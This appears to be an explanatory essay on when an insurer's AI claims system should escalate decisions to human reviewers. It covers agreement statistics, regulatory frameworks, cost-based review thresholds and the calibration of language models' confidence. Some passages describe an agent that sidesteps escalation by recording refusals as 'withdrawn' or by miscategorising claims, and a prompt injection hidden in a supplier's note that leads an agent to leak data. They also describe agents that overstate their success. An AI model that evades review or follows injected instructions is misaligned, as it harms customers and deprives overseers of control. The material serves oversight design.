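Exact criteria are also easier to game. A dishonest builder who learns that a person checks every payment above £5,000 can send in two bills of £4,000 each, whereas "important" gives him no figure to stay below. But a vague rule lets the company's own staff cheat. When the queue is long, a tired team can decide that fewer claims are important this week, and no auditor could show that it had broken the rule. The insurer can make the builder's trick harder by adding up all the bills for one incident and checking some payments at random, but it has no comparable way to catch staff who narrow the meaning of "important".

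The objections apply mostly to a rule made up only of exact criteria. The insurer could add a residual clause to its list of criteria, under which a named person may send any other claim for review and must record the reason. Hart thinks every legal system makes a similar compromise, setting firm rules over large areas and leaving some questions for an informed official to settle when they arise. He also describes legislatures that set a general standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and leave a specialist body to write detailed rules for each industry. The named person at the insurer could do the same on a small scale, for example by adding batteries to the list after the third battery claim.

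The residual clause should let this person add reviews but never cancel one that a criterion requires. Otherwise the whole rule would again depend on one person's idea of what is important. The manager also needs to see unusual claims that the criteria did not catch, from a source such as a random sample or the staff who answer customers' calls.

Hart also argues that fixed rules work well where one feature of a situation is so important that few other facts would change anyone's mind. His example is killing, where the exceptions to the ban, such as self-defence, are few and fairly easy to describe. For the insurer, a refusal that leaves a family unable to live in its house is a similar case, because it's hard to think of further facts that would make a human check unnecessary. "Claims that seem odd" is poorly suited to a fixed rule, because what makes a claim odd varies from one claim to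 the next.

A rule's words still settle some cases, even though others are hard. According to Schauer, Hart invented the park example partly to answer the legal realists, scholars who stressed how much rules leave undecided. Hart thought many of them had spent so long on difficult appeals that they had lost sight of the everyday cases in which a rule's meaning is plain. "Important" has plain cases too. Everyone at the insurer would review a claim for a house that burned to the ground, and hardly anyone would review one for a cracked flowerpot. The number of claims between these two is what matters in practice, and the insurer can measure it.

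### Measuring whether two readers agree

The measurement requires a set of past claims and two people who know the business. Each person applies the rule to every claim without seeing the other's answers, and the insurer counts how often they agree. Suppose the insurer runs this test on 100 claims, first with "important" and then with exact criteria. The results are invented.

| | "Important" | Exact criteria |
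|---|---|---|
| Claims both readers would review | 15 | 24 |
| Claims both readers would skip | 65 | 74 |
| Claims only one of them would review | 20 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 98% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.95 |

Most of the 80% agreement could come from luck. The 20 disputed claims split evenly, so each reader sends 10 that the other would skip, and each sends 25 of the 100 claims in total. If both readers had picked their 25 claims at random, the chance that both would review a given claim would be 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, and the chance that both would skip it would be 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%. They would therefore agree on 62.5% of claims on average.

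Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It divides the agreement that the readers achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For "important", kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. For the exact criteria, it is (0.98 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or about 0.95.

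Correcting for chance agreement matters most when reviews are rare. Two readers who each picked 5 claims out of 100 at random would agree on about 90% of the claims, but their kappa would be close to zero.

For a customer, a kappa of 0.47 means that whether a claim gets reviewed depends partly on which reader handles it. Of the 25 claims that one reader would send to review, the other would skip 10. Managers are unlikely to notice this from monthly review counts, because both readers send the same number of claims.

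The disputed claims are more useful than the statistic because they show what to fix in the rule. If the readers disagree about the £150 lock because one is thinking of the company's money and the other of the customer's, the rule is ambiguous and the insurer has to state whose loss counts. If both are thinking of the customer's loss and still disagree about whether £900 is important, the insurer needs a threshold. The two disagreements left under the exact criteria might have a different cause. For example, one reader might have used the amount before subtracting the excess, the part of a loss that the customer bears, and the other the amount after.

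Kappa depends on which claims the insurer chooses. A set full of obvious cases, such as burned houses and flowerpots, would make any rule look clearer than it is. Kappa also measures only agreement, so a useless rule, such as reviewing every claim whose number ends in 7, would score a perfect 1.

### What studies of agreement have found

Two papers from 2026 measured agreement on questions close to the insurer's. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as installing a software package or deleting a folder, and deliberately included many hard cases. A language model played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strictly compliant, and labelled each action as safe, in need of approval, or blocked in each role. Fleiss' kappa, a similar statistic for more than two raters, was 0.52.

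The cautious and compliant personas agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. The pragmatic persona agreed much less with the cautious one (0.42) and the compliant one (0.47). It labelled 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious persona labelled only 45 safe, so from the same list the pragmatic persona would have stopped 38 actions and the cautious one 80. This would make a large difference to the review load, and Turan also simulated what happens when reviewers tire as their queue grows.

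To create a reference for refining and testing the language model that sorted software tools, Yan had three people label 120 of the tools by what they do. The labelers recorded the type of action (such as reading, deleting, sending or spending), whether the tool handles sensitive data, and whether it affects anyone or anything beyond the user's own environment. Agreement was far higher, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for the last two questions. For the type of action, Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that suits items with several labels, was 0.88.

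The comparison only suggests that people agree about consequences and disagree about risk, because the tasks and the material were different. Yan used human annotators with a codebook, who saw only each tool's name, description and input format. Turan used personas, and acknowledges that they are only a stand-in for people. Turan also gave the personas different attitudes to risk, so some of the disagreement was built in. Three real claims handlers with the same training might agree more than the personas did, or less, since real people differ in more ways than caution.

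An older experiment on a different subject offers a better comparison. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group, asked whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. Another group, given detailed guidelines and asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, reached 0.78. Since the people were assigned at random and the posts were the same, the instructions are the most plausible explanation for the difference.

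The remaining group of 20 people also had to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, but they got only a short definition. Their kappa was 0.15, no better than that of the people who went by their feelings. Röttger and colleagues suggest that people with so little guidance fall back on their own views. An insurer that added a one-sentence definition, such as "important means having serious consequences for the customer or the company", would probably get much the same result, because its staff would then have to decide what "serious" means.

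Hate speech is harder to define than the amount on a claim form, so exact criteria for claims could well score above 0.78. The score would drop again for any criterion that requires interpretation, such as "the customer is vulnerable". Röttger and colleagues also found that detailed guidelines have drawbacks. They take knowledge of the subject to write and time to learn, and they still leave gaps that people fill with their own judgment. Facebook's guidelines for its moderators ran to 300 pages. The insurer can keep its own list much shorter by choosing criteria that staff or simple software can read directly from the file.

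## Escalation criteria that can be observed

The insurer can check each criterion it considers against three conditions:

1. The record shows it before the decision takes effect. "Claims that lead to a complaint" would pick out many wrong refusals, but nobody can identify those claims until the customers have complained. The insurer could instead ask on its claim form whether the family can still live in the house.
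2. Two people read it the same way. They may disagree about whether a customer is vulnerable, but not about whether the customer ticked a box asking for extra help.
3. The AI system under review cannot alter it. If the system assigns each claim to a category, the criterion "all fire claims" depends on its choice, and a fire that it files under "electrical fault" never reaches a reviewer.

An AI agent can prevent a case from meeting an escalation criterion without trying to avoid review. Suppose the insurer escalates all refusals, and the agent closes a claim as "withdrawn" because the customer took three weeks to send a photograph. The customer gets no money, but the claim is not escalated because it was not recorded as a refusal. Separate software should therefore apply the criteria, using sources that the agent cannot write to, such as the customer's original form and the bank's payment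 records.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). For higher-risk actions, IMDA suggests fixed controls in the surrounding software rather than instructions in the agent's prompt. Blocking a tool, for example, is more reliable than telling the agent not to use it. At the insurer, the payment software could hold every payment above a limit until a reviewer releases it. If the insurer instead instructs the AI system to pass large claims to a person, it is relying on the system to apply the rule to itself.

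In Canada, automated sorting can itself require oversight. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments must follow the directive when software sorts applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria. They don't have to follow it when software sorts by rules that are set in law and need no judgment, such as rules based on the applicant's age or province.

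### Eight kinds of criterion

The main criteria fall into eight kinds, and each misses errors that another would catch. The examples and figures in the table are invented.

| Kind | Criterion at the insurer | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | The system is about to cancel a policy | Rare and serious steps, whatever the sum | Errors in everyday payments and refusals |
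| Amount | The system is about to pay more than £1,000 | Expensive overpayments | Wrong refusals, and large sums in small instalments |
| Direction | The customer will get less than they claimed | Wrong refusals and underpayments | Overpayments and fraud |
| Reversibility | A contractor will scrap or demolish something | Mistakes that nobody can undo | Harm from delay, such as a month without a working lock |
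| Who is affected | The customer ticked "we cannot live in the house" | Ordinary errors with severe effects | Customers who skip the question |
| Estimated chance of error | The system reports less than 90% confidence | Claims with blurred photographs or missing papers | Confident errors |
| Unfamiliar input | Fewer than 20 past claims involve the same item | The first claim for a home battery | New problems with familiar items |
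| Request | The customer asked for a person | Errors that the customer can see | Customers who don't ask, including those whom the system overpaid |

The type of action is usually the easiest criterion to apply, because software has to call a particular function to cancel a policy or order a demolition. Tencent uses this criterion for CodeBuddy, an AI agent that writes and runs code. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, the agent can read files freely but needs an engineer's approval to edit them, run commands or fetch something from the internet. An approval to edit files lasts for one session, while an approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. Long-lasting approvals save time, but they could let a harmful command through because it resembles a harmless one. CodeBuddy can require fresh approval when a command looks suspicious, even if the engineer has already allowed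 commands like it.

This criterion is too coarse for most of the insurer's work. Nearly all of the 10,000 monthly claims end in a payment or a refusal, so escalating every payment or every refusal could overwhelm the reviewers.

The cases this criterion catches depend on whether the insurer sets the limit on the amount paid or the amount claimed. A limit on payments can't catch a wrong refusal, because the insurer pays nothing when it refuses a claim. A limit on the amount claimed catches large refusals but misses the £150 lock. The insurer should calculate the limit from costs and error rates.

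The direction of an error matters because the company's accounts may eventually reveal an overpayment, while a wrong refusal is visible mainly to the customer. But escalating only outright refusals misses partial payments and claims that the system closes for lack of documents. Comparing the sum claimed with the sum paid catches all of these. The software has to subtract the policy excess from the sum claimed first, or it will also escalate nearly every correct payment.

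"Irreversible" is open to interpretation, so the insurer has to turn it into a list of actions. IMDA's examples are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Taken literally, these cover every claim, since each one ends with a letter or a payment. The insurer can correct a letter the next day, but it can't restore a piano that a contractor has scrapped. For each action it considers listing, the insurer could ask whether it could put the customer back in the same position within a few days.

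Criteria about the people affected can protect them but can also discriminate against them. *When is a decision automated* describes a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. The level affected how closely officials examined each application. In 2020 two civil society organisations, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, challenged the tool as discriminatory, because applicants of "suspect" nationalities got higher risk scores and more scrutiny.

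More human review did not help those applicants. The insurer's reviews are meant to correct errors, but they also delay claims, and a reviewer who expects fraud from certain customers could harm those customers. It is safer to select claims for review by circumstances that make an error worse, such as an uninhabitable house, than by traits such as nationality.

The insurer can measure how unfamiliar a claim is by counting similar claims in its records. The count should use the customer's own description of the item, since the AI system might file a home battery under "electrical appliance" and find thousands of similar claims. If the threshold is twenty claims, the system would decide every later battery claim alone, even if it had got the first twenty wrong, so somebody should check the reviewers' corrections before the count reaches twenty. IMDA also gives an example of unusual output,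 a delivery route twice as long as the median. The insurer could likewise escalate any repair bill that is twice the median for that kind of repair.

A customer's request for human review is easy to detect, and the customer has seen the damage, so they may know things that aren't in the file. However, few people ask, as Cigna's own estimate of appeals suggests. The insurer can offer a human review on the claim form and again just before it refuses a claim. Customers who struggle with forms would probably still ask less often than others, and some of them would need the review most.

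### Why the system's confidence is not enough

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to an answer, and escalating low-scoring answers can help direct scarce reviewers to errors. If the scores track accuracy, reviewers will find more errors among claims with 60% confidence than among those with 98%. But this criterion doesn't meet the third condition, because the scores come from the system under review, which, like Yan's sorter of software tools, can be confident in its worst mistakes.

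Escalating claims by confidence score would miss errors even if the scores were accurate on average. A system is *calibrated* if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. If the insurer's system decides 1,000 claims with 98% confidence and gets 980 right, it is perfectly calibrated on those claims. But the 20 wrong decisions could all be refusals of claims for water that leaked from a neighbour's flat, because the system has misunderstood one clause in the policy. It would then wrongly refuse every such claim, and a rule that escalated claims below 90% confidence would send none of them to a reviewer.

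Moving the threshold to 99% would catch all 20 errors, but reviewers would also have to check the 980 correct decisions. At 12 minutes each, the 1,000 reviews would take 200 hours. Escalating the refusals would catch the same 20 errors, probably with far fewer reviews, because it doesn't depend on the system's confidence.

The insurer could train a second model on past claims that people had checked, to estimate the chance that the first model's decision is wrong. This would help if the two models made different mistakes. The second model would be least reliable for errors that the earlier checks had missed, and for claims unlike any in its training data.

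Low confidence is therefore a good reason to add a review, but if a claim meets another criterion, the insurer should review it however confident the system is. IMDA suggests showing the reviewer a confidence score in the review request. That could help the reviewer decide where to look first, but a score of 98% could also encourage automation bias when the system is wrong.

### Payments and steps that add up

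A criterion also needs a *unit of decision*, the thing the insurer applies it to. Suppose the insurer reviews every payment above £1,000, and a customer gets ten payments of £900. The customer gets £9,000 without a review because the criterion applies to each payment separately. This happens whether the customer is splitting one large claim on purpose or a builder is simply sending a bill for each room.

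The insurer can fix this by requiring a review whenever a payment would bring a customer's unreviewed total above £1,000, and resetting that total to zero after each review. The first £900 payment would go through without review. The second would bring the total to £1,800 and go to a reviewer, who would see both payments. Reviewers would examine every second payment, or five of the ten, and the customer could never receive more than £1,000 between reviews. If the total never reset, reviewers would have to examine nine of the ten.

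The period the total covers also matters. If the total resets each calendar month, a customer can get £900 on 31 March and another £900 on 1 April. A rolling total over the previous 30 days closes this gap, but a customer who gets £900 every 31 days could still collect twelve payments in a year, or £10,800. A longer period catches more of these repeated payments, but it also catches more customers with legitimate claims, such as those who have a burst pipe and a burglary in the same year.

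The insurer must also decide whose payments to add up. A total for each customer misses a builder who sends inflated bills for ten different customers, so the insurer also needs a total for each bank account it pays. Neither total would catch a fault that adds £40 to every payment, because no customer or builder would receive a suspicious sum. If the system paid 8,000 claims in a month, the fault would cost the insurer £320,000, which a total for the whole system could reveal.

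Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, caps the total that its payroll agent can transfer, according to another of IMDA's case studies. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets the cap at base salaries plus a margin. The margin can be narrow because payroll is predictable. An insurer's payments can jump after a storm, so it would need a looser cap, or would have to send the day's payments to a manager instead of blocking them when they exceed the cap.

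Money is easy to add up, but an agent can also reach a forbidden result through permitted steps that involve no money. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, and the auditor is an approved recipient, so nothing in the request looks wrong. At the insurer, an agent might be allowed to read a customer's medical letter, write a summary of the damage and email a builder. If the summary quotes the letter, those three permitted steps disclose the customer's illness to the builder.

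To catch this, the software has to track where each file came from. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built links each new file to everything the agent read to create it, and to the sources of that material. It uses recorded events rather than the agent's own account, and it works without establishing whether the agent actually copied a sensitive passage. "The email contains a file that derives from a medical letter" can then serve as an escalation criterion. In a test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it also blocked the actions it flagged, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

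The reviewer also has to see how the steps connect. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. The volunteers saw one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 23.4 seconds |
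| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain: after adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Even with the best display, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so sending the right action to a person doesn't guarantee that it will be stopped.

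### Grades for a whole system

All the criteria so far pick out a single case, or a group of payments or steps. Many official frameworks instead grade the whole AI system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, does this in its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026). The EDPS asks for more formal and robust oversight where processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, and accepts a lighter approach where the risk is lower.

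Canadian federal departments must use a questionnaire to score an automated decision system before they put it into use. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the percentage of those points a system receives determines its impact level.

Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a human must make the final decision.

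| Level | Share of maximum score | Expected impact | Can the system make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Yes |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Yes |
| III | 51–75% | High | No |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | No |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). The proposed amendment kept the boundary between Levels II and III and described the human role more fully (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024). At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At Levels III and IV, people would also review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. The adopted wording may differ, so a department should check Appendix C of the directive in force. The questionnaire guidance,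 dated May 2026, still ties the extent of human involvement to the level.

A system that scores 88 out of 169 points, or 52%, is in Level III, where a human has to make every final decision.

The questionnaire also has 41 questions about *mitigation*, the steps a department takes to reduce the risks, such as consulting experts, keeping audit trails and protecting personal data. The questions are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of them, or 62 points, can deduct 15% from its risk score. For the system with 88 points, this lowers the score to 74.8 out of 169, or 44%, and the system drops to Level II. The directive then no longer requires a human to make the final decision.

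Yet the Government of Canada states on the same page that implementing mitigation measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". The deduction is part of calculating the level, while this statement seems to refer to the measures that the directive requires once a project has its level. Carrying out those measures doesn't lower the level by itself, but a department can complete a new assessment with updated information, and must complete a second one before the system goes into use. If it can count the new measures as mitigation in that assessment, they could help to lower the level.

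This matters for oversight because good record-keeping and privacy protection don't replace a person who checks decisions. A department could earn the deduction with thorough paperwork and then remove the person who would have caught the wrong refusals. There is a case for the deduction, since it rewards departments for making their systems safer, and 15% is too little to move a system with a very high score out of Level III. For example, a system with 120 points would still score 60% after the deduction.

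Under the EU's AI Act, some systems used in sensitive areas can be exempt from the high-risk category if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes European Commission guidelines under which a provider cannot classify a system as low-risk simply by requiring human involvement. Promising human review therefore isn't enough to exempt a system from the high-risk rules, including those that make the review effective.

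Under Canada's questionnaire, departments must also select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. The same rule applied in an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. If the department with 88 points didn't know the answers that should have added four of them, it would score 84, or 49.7%, and its system would be rated Level II because the department knew less about it. Departments complete the first assessment at the start of the design phase, when some answers don't exist yet, so the second assessment could correct the score. But if the department still doesn't know the answers when the system is ready, the score stays low.

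A review rule should treat missing information as a reason to escalate. If a claim has no readable amount, the insurer should handle it as though it were above the limit. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built similarly has a separate result, "unknown", for actions whose history is incomplete. In their test, it blocked those actions along with the violations.

When many questions are combined into one score, low scores in some areas can also offset a high score for impact. In the Canadian questionnaire, questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52, while the type of decision is worth only 8. A system with the maximum for both impact and decision type but nothing elsewhere would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. A real system would get some points in the other areas, but it would need 27 more to be clearly in Level III. A criterion for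 single cases avoids this problem because one serious feature, such as an uninhabitable house, is enough to trigger a review.

The insurer can't use a grade to choose which claims to review. If it adopted Canada's levels and its system were graded Level III, people would have to make all 10,000 decisions a month, which would take more than five times the hours the three reviewers have. At Level II, the system could decide every claim alone, including the refusal that leaves a family without a home. Grades work better for decisions about the whole system, such as who must approve its launch and what training its users need, and Canada's directive uses them for both. An organisation can grade its system first and then write criteria for individual cases.

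### Singapore's checkpoints for AI agents

Section 2.2.2 of IMDA's framework (version 1.5) is closer to what the insurer needs because it covers individual actions. IMDA advises organisations to define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries" at which an agent must wait for human approval, and names four kinds.

| Checkpoint | IMDA's examples | What the organisation has to settle |
|---|---|---|
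| High-stakes actions and decisions | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in healthcare or law, actions that may trigger liability | Which data are sensitive, which stakes are high, and how likely liability has to be |
| Irreversible actions | Permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments | Whether every message and payment counts |
| Outlier or atypical behaviour | Opening a database outside the agent's work, or choosing a route twice as long as the median | What is normal, and how far from normal an action has to be |
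| User-defined boundaries | Purchases above an amount that the user chooses | The amount, and who counts as the user |

Some of these examples are already usable criteria. Software can detect that an agent is about to delete a file permanently or has chosen a route twice as long as the median. But "high-stakes" is no clearer than "important", so an organisation that copied it into its own rule would have the same disagreements.

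IMDA has good reason to leave such terms open, because it is writing for every organisation that uses AI agents, and a payment limit that suits a bank would be useless to a florist. In its case studies, companies fill in the details themselves. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, requires human approval at named stages, including the shortlist and the final selection. These approvals are easy to observe, but a recruiter who approves a shortlist may never look at the candidates left off it.

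For user-defined boundaries, the insurer would have to decide who counts as the "user". If the user is the claims manager, the manager could raise the payment limit whenever the queue gets long. If the user is the customer, some customers might ask for a person to check any refusal, while others might prefer a faster answer. IMDA describes these boundaries as an addition to those the organisation sets, so the insurer could let them add reviews but never cancel any, as its residual clause does.

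A list of criteria won't cover actions that the agent became able to take only after the list was written. IMDA suggests denying an action by default if no approval policy covers it. If the insurer later let its system negotiate prices with builders, the software would block each negotiation until somebody decided which ones need a review.

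## Deriving a threshold from costs and error rates

Several of the insurer's criteria still need a number. A payment limit of £1,000 or a minimum confidence of 90% is a guess until somebody works out how much a review costs and how much loss it prevents.

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) solved a simpler version of this problem for pattern-recognition machines, which can either answer a case or *reject* it and hand it over. Under Chow's rule, which *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives in a general form, the machine should reject a case when the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the cost of rejecting. If an error costs £100 and a rejection costs £20, the machine should reject every case that it has at least a 20% chance of getting wrong.

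In this simple form, the only cost of a rejection is a fixed one. But an insurer that hands a claim to a person pays for that person's time and may still get the wrong answer, because reviewers miss errors.

### The formula for a review

The insurer needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the AI system's decision is wrong
- L, the loss if the wrong decision stands
- d, the catch rate
- c, the cost of a review

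Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, the insurer spends c, and the reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the errors, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The review is worth doing when it is the cheaper option:

p × L > c + p × (1 − d) × L

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves

p × d × L > c

so the threshold for p is c ÷ (d × L). *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses the same condition for consulting any expert, human or machine: it pays when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

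Suppose, using invented figures, that a review costs the insurer £8 (12 minutes at £40 an hour) and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong decisions they see. If a wrong refusal would cost the customer £200, the threshold is 8 ÷ (0.8 × 200), or 5%. If it would cost £4,000, the threshold is 0.25%.

An insurer that used a 5% threshold for every claim would skip some worthwhile reviews and carry out others that cost more than they save. It would skip a £4,000 claim with a 2% chance of error, although an £8 review would prevent an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × £4,000, or £64. It would also review a £100 claim with an 8% chance of error, although that would prevent an expected loss of only £6.40. Any rule that escalates claims below 95% confidence, whatever their size, has this problem.

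For an overpayment, L is only the difference between the payment and the correct sum, not the full amount of the claim. L also has to include what the customer loses. A wrong refusal saves the company money, at least until the customer complains, so if L covered only the company's losses, the formula would almost never justify reviewing a refusal.

The cost of a review can vary too, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule that allows for this. If a storm claim with forty photographs takes 30 minutes to review, c is £20, and the threshold for a £200 loss rises to 12.5%.

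The catch rate matters just as much. If it falls to 20%, the threshold for a £200 loss rises from 5% to 20%. The higher threshold means fewer reviews, which makes sense because a review that misses four errors out of five is mostly a waste of £8. Improving the reviews is usually better than doing fewer of them. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a better display raised the share of unsafe requests that volunteers stopped from 45% to about 76%. The same improvement at the insurer would lower the threshold for a £200 loss from 8.9% to 5.3%, if a review still cost £8.

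### When reviewers overturn correct decisions

Reviewers also change decisions that were right. Suppose they overturn 2% of the correct decisions they see, at a cost of £200 each. Reviewing a correct decision then causes an expected loss of £4, and a review is worth doing when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × £4

For a £200 loss, this becomes 160p > 12 − 4p, so the threshold rises from 5% to about 7.3%.

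The effect can be much larger for expensive claims. If wrongly overturning a £4,000 decision also costs £4,000, the expected loss from reviewing each correct decision is £80, and the threshold rises from 0.25% to about 2.7%. The £4,000 claim with a 2% chance of error is then no longer worth reviewing. In 1,000 such claims, the AI system makes 20 errors. The reviewers correct 16 of them but overturn about 20 of the 980 correct decisions. An insurer that wants to review large claims should therefore find out how often its reviewers overturn correct decisions, as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

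Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that reviewing a set of cases makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI system on those cases. They tested this with software that predicts from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. The software was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days, and on about 93% of the days their rule selected for review. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

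The threshold should also reflect how much harm each kind of error does. In Yu and colleagues' main scenario, missing a dangerously warm day costs as much as 100 reviews, and a false alarm costs as much as three. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, a prediction of "safe" therefore needs a review when its chance of error is above 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" only when it is above 33%. The insurer could likewise set a lower threshold for refusals than for payments of the same size, since losing £200 usually hurts a customer more than it hurts an insurance company.

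### Checking the chance of error against past claims

The insurer knows c and can measure d with planted errors, but it has to estimate p for each claim. It can base that estimate on the system's own confidence, treating 98% confidence as a 2% chance of error, but only if the system is calibrated.

Under Chow's rule, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a case lies, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If the threshold is 20%, it makes no difference whether the chance of error is 4% or 12%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly known, which is impossible in practice, but a bad estimate does damage only when it puts a claim on the wrong side of the threshold.

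To test calibration, the insurer can draw past claims at random, have people determine the right answer for each, and group the claims by the system's confidence. The results below are invented and cover 2,000 claims.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Average confidence | Share of decisions that were right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% or more | 1,500 | 99% | 97% | 2 points |
| 90% to under 98% | 400 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
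| Under 90% | 100 | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

This system is overconfident in every group. For a claim with £500 at stake, the threshold for review is a 2% chance of error. A confidence of 99% implies a 1% chance, so the claim would not be reviewed. But the real chance is 3%, and a review costing £8 would prevent £12 of expected loss. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its number of claims, is called the *expected calibration error*, and here it is 3.25 points. The insurer can correct the scores by replacing each one with the accuracy of its group.

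The sample has to be random because the claims sent to review are not typical. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that learn from human feedback and whose escalation decisions determine which cases get it. An insurer that checked only escalated claims would learn nothing about the errors the system made confidently and did not escalate.

Low thresholds require a lot of evidence. If a random sample of n claims contains no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that a group of £4,000 claims is below the 0.25% threshold, it would have to check 1,200 of them without finding an error, which would take 240 hours. Yu and colleagues, who fitted their estimates to 1,195 days, similarly concluded that they would need a longer record to settle cases near their 1% threshold. For large claims, it may be simpler to escalate by amount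 and ignore the confidence score.

### Language models' stated confidence

If the insurer's system uses a language model, the easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, but recent tests suggest that these scores need correcting before they go into the formula.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. For guesses of a person's age at death to within one year, they stated a 34.2% chance of being right, but the true chance was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. If claims follow the same pattern, the confidence scores will be most misleading on the difficult ones.

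The models also rounded. On the same task, the chat models (which Michael and colleagues distinguish from reasoning models) gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers. A score that jumps from 95% to 100% can't show whether a claim is above or below a threshold of 0.25%.

Calibration differs widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105.

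A quarter of the questions were deliberately unanswerable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, so the test was probably harsher than ordinary claims would be. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, not just calibration. Still, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's older 2.5 models, so an insurer that switches to a newer model should repeat its calibration test.

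The gap can be much wider when an agent works through a long task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then had a second agent running on the same model estimate whether each solution was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
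| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence in GPT-5.1 agents on all five of its benchmarks, with expected calibration errors of 24 to 66 points.

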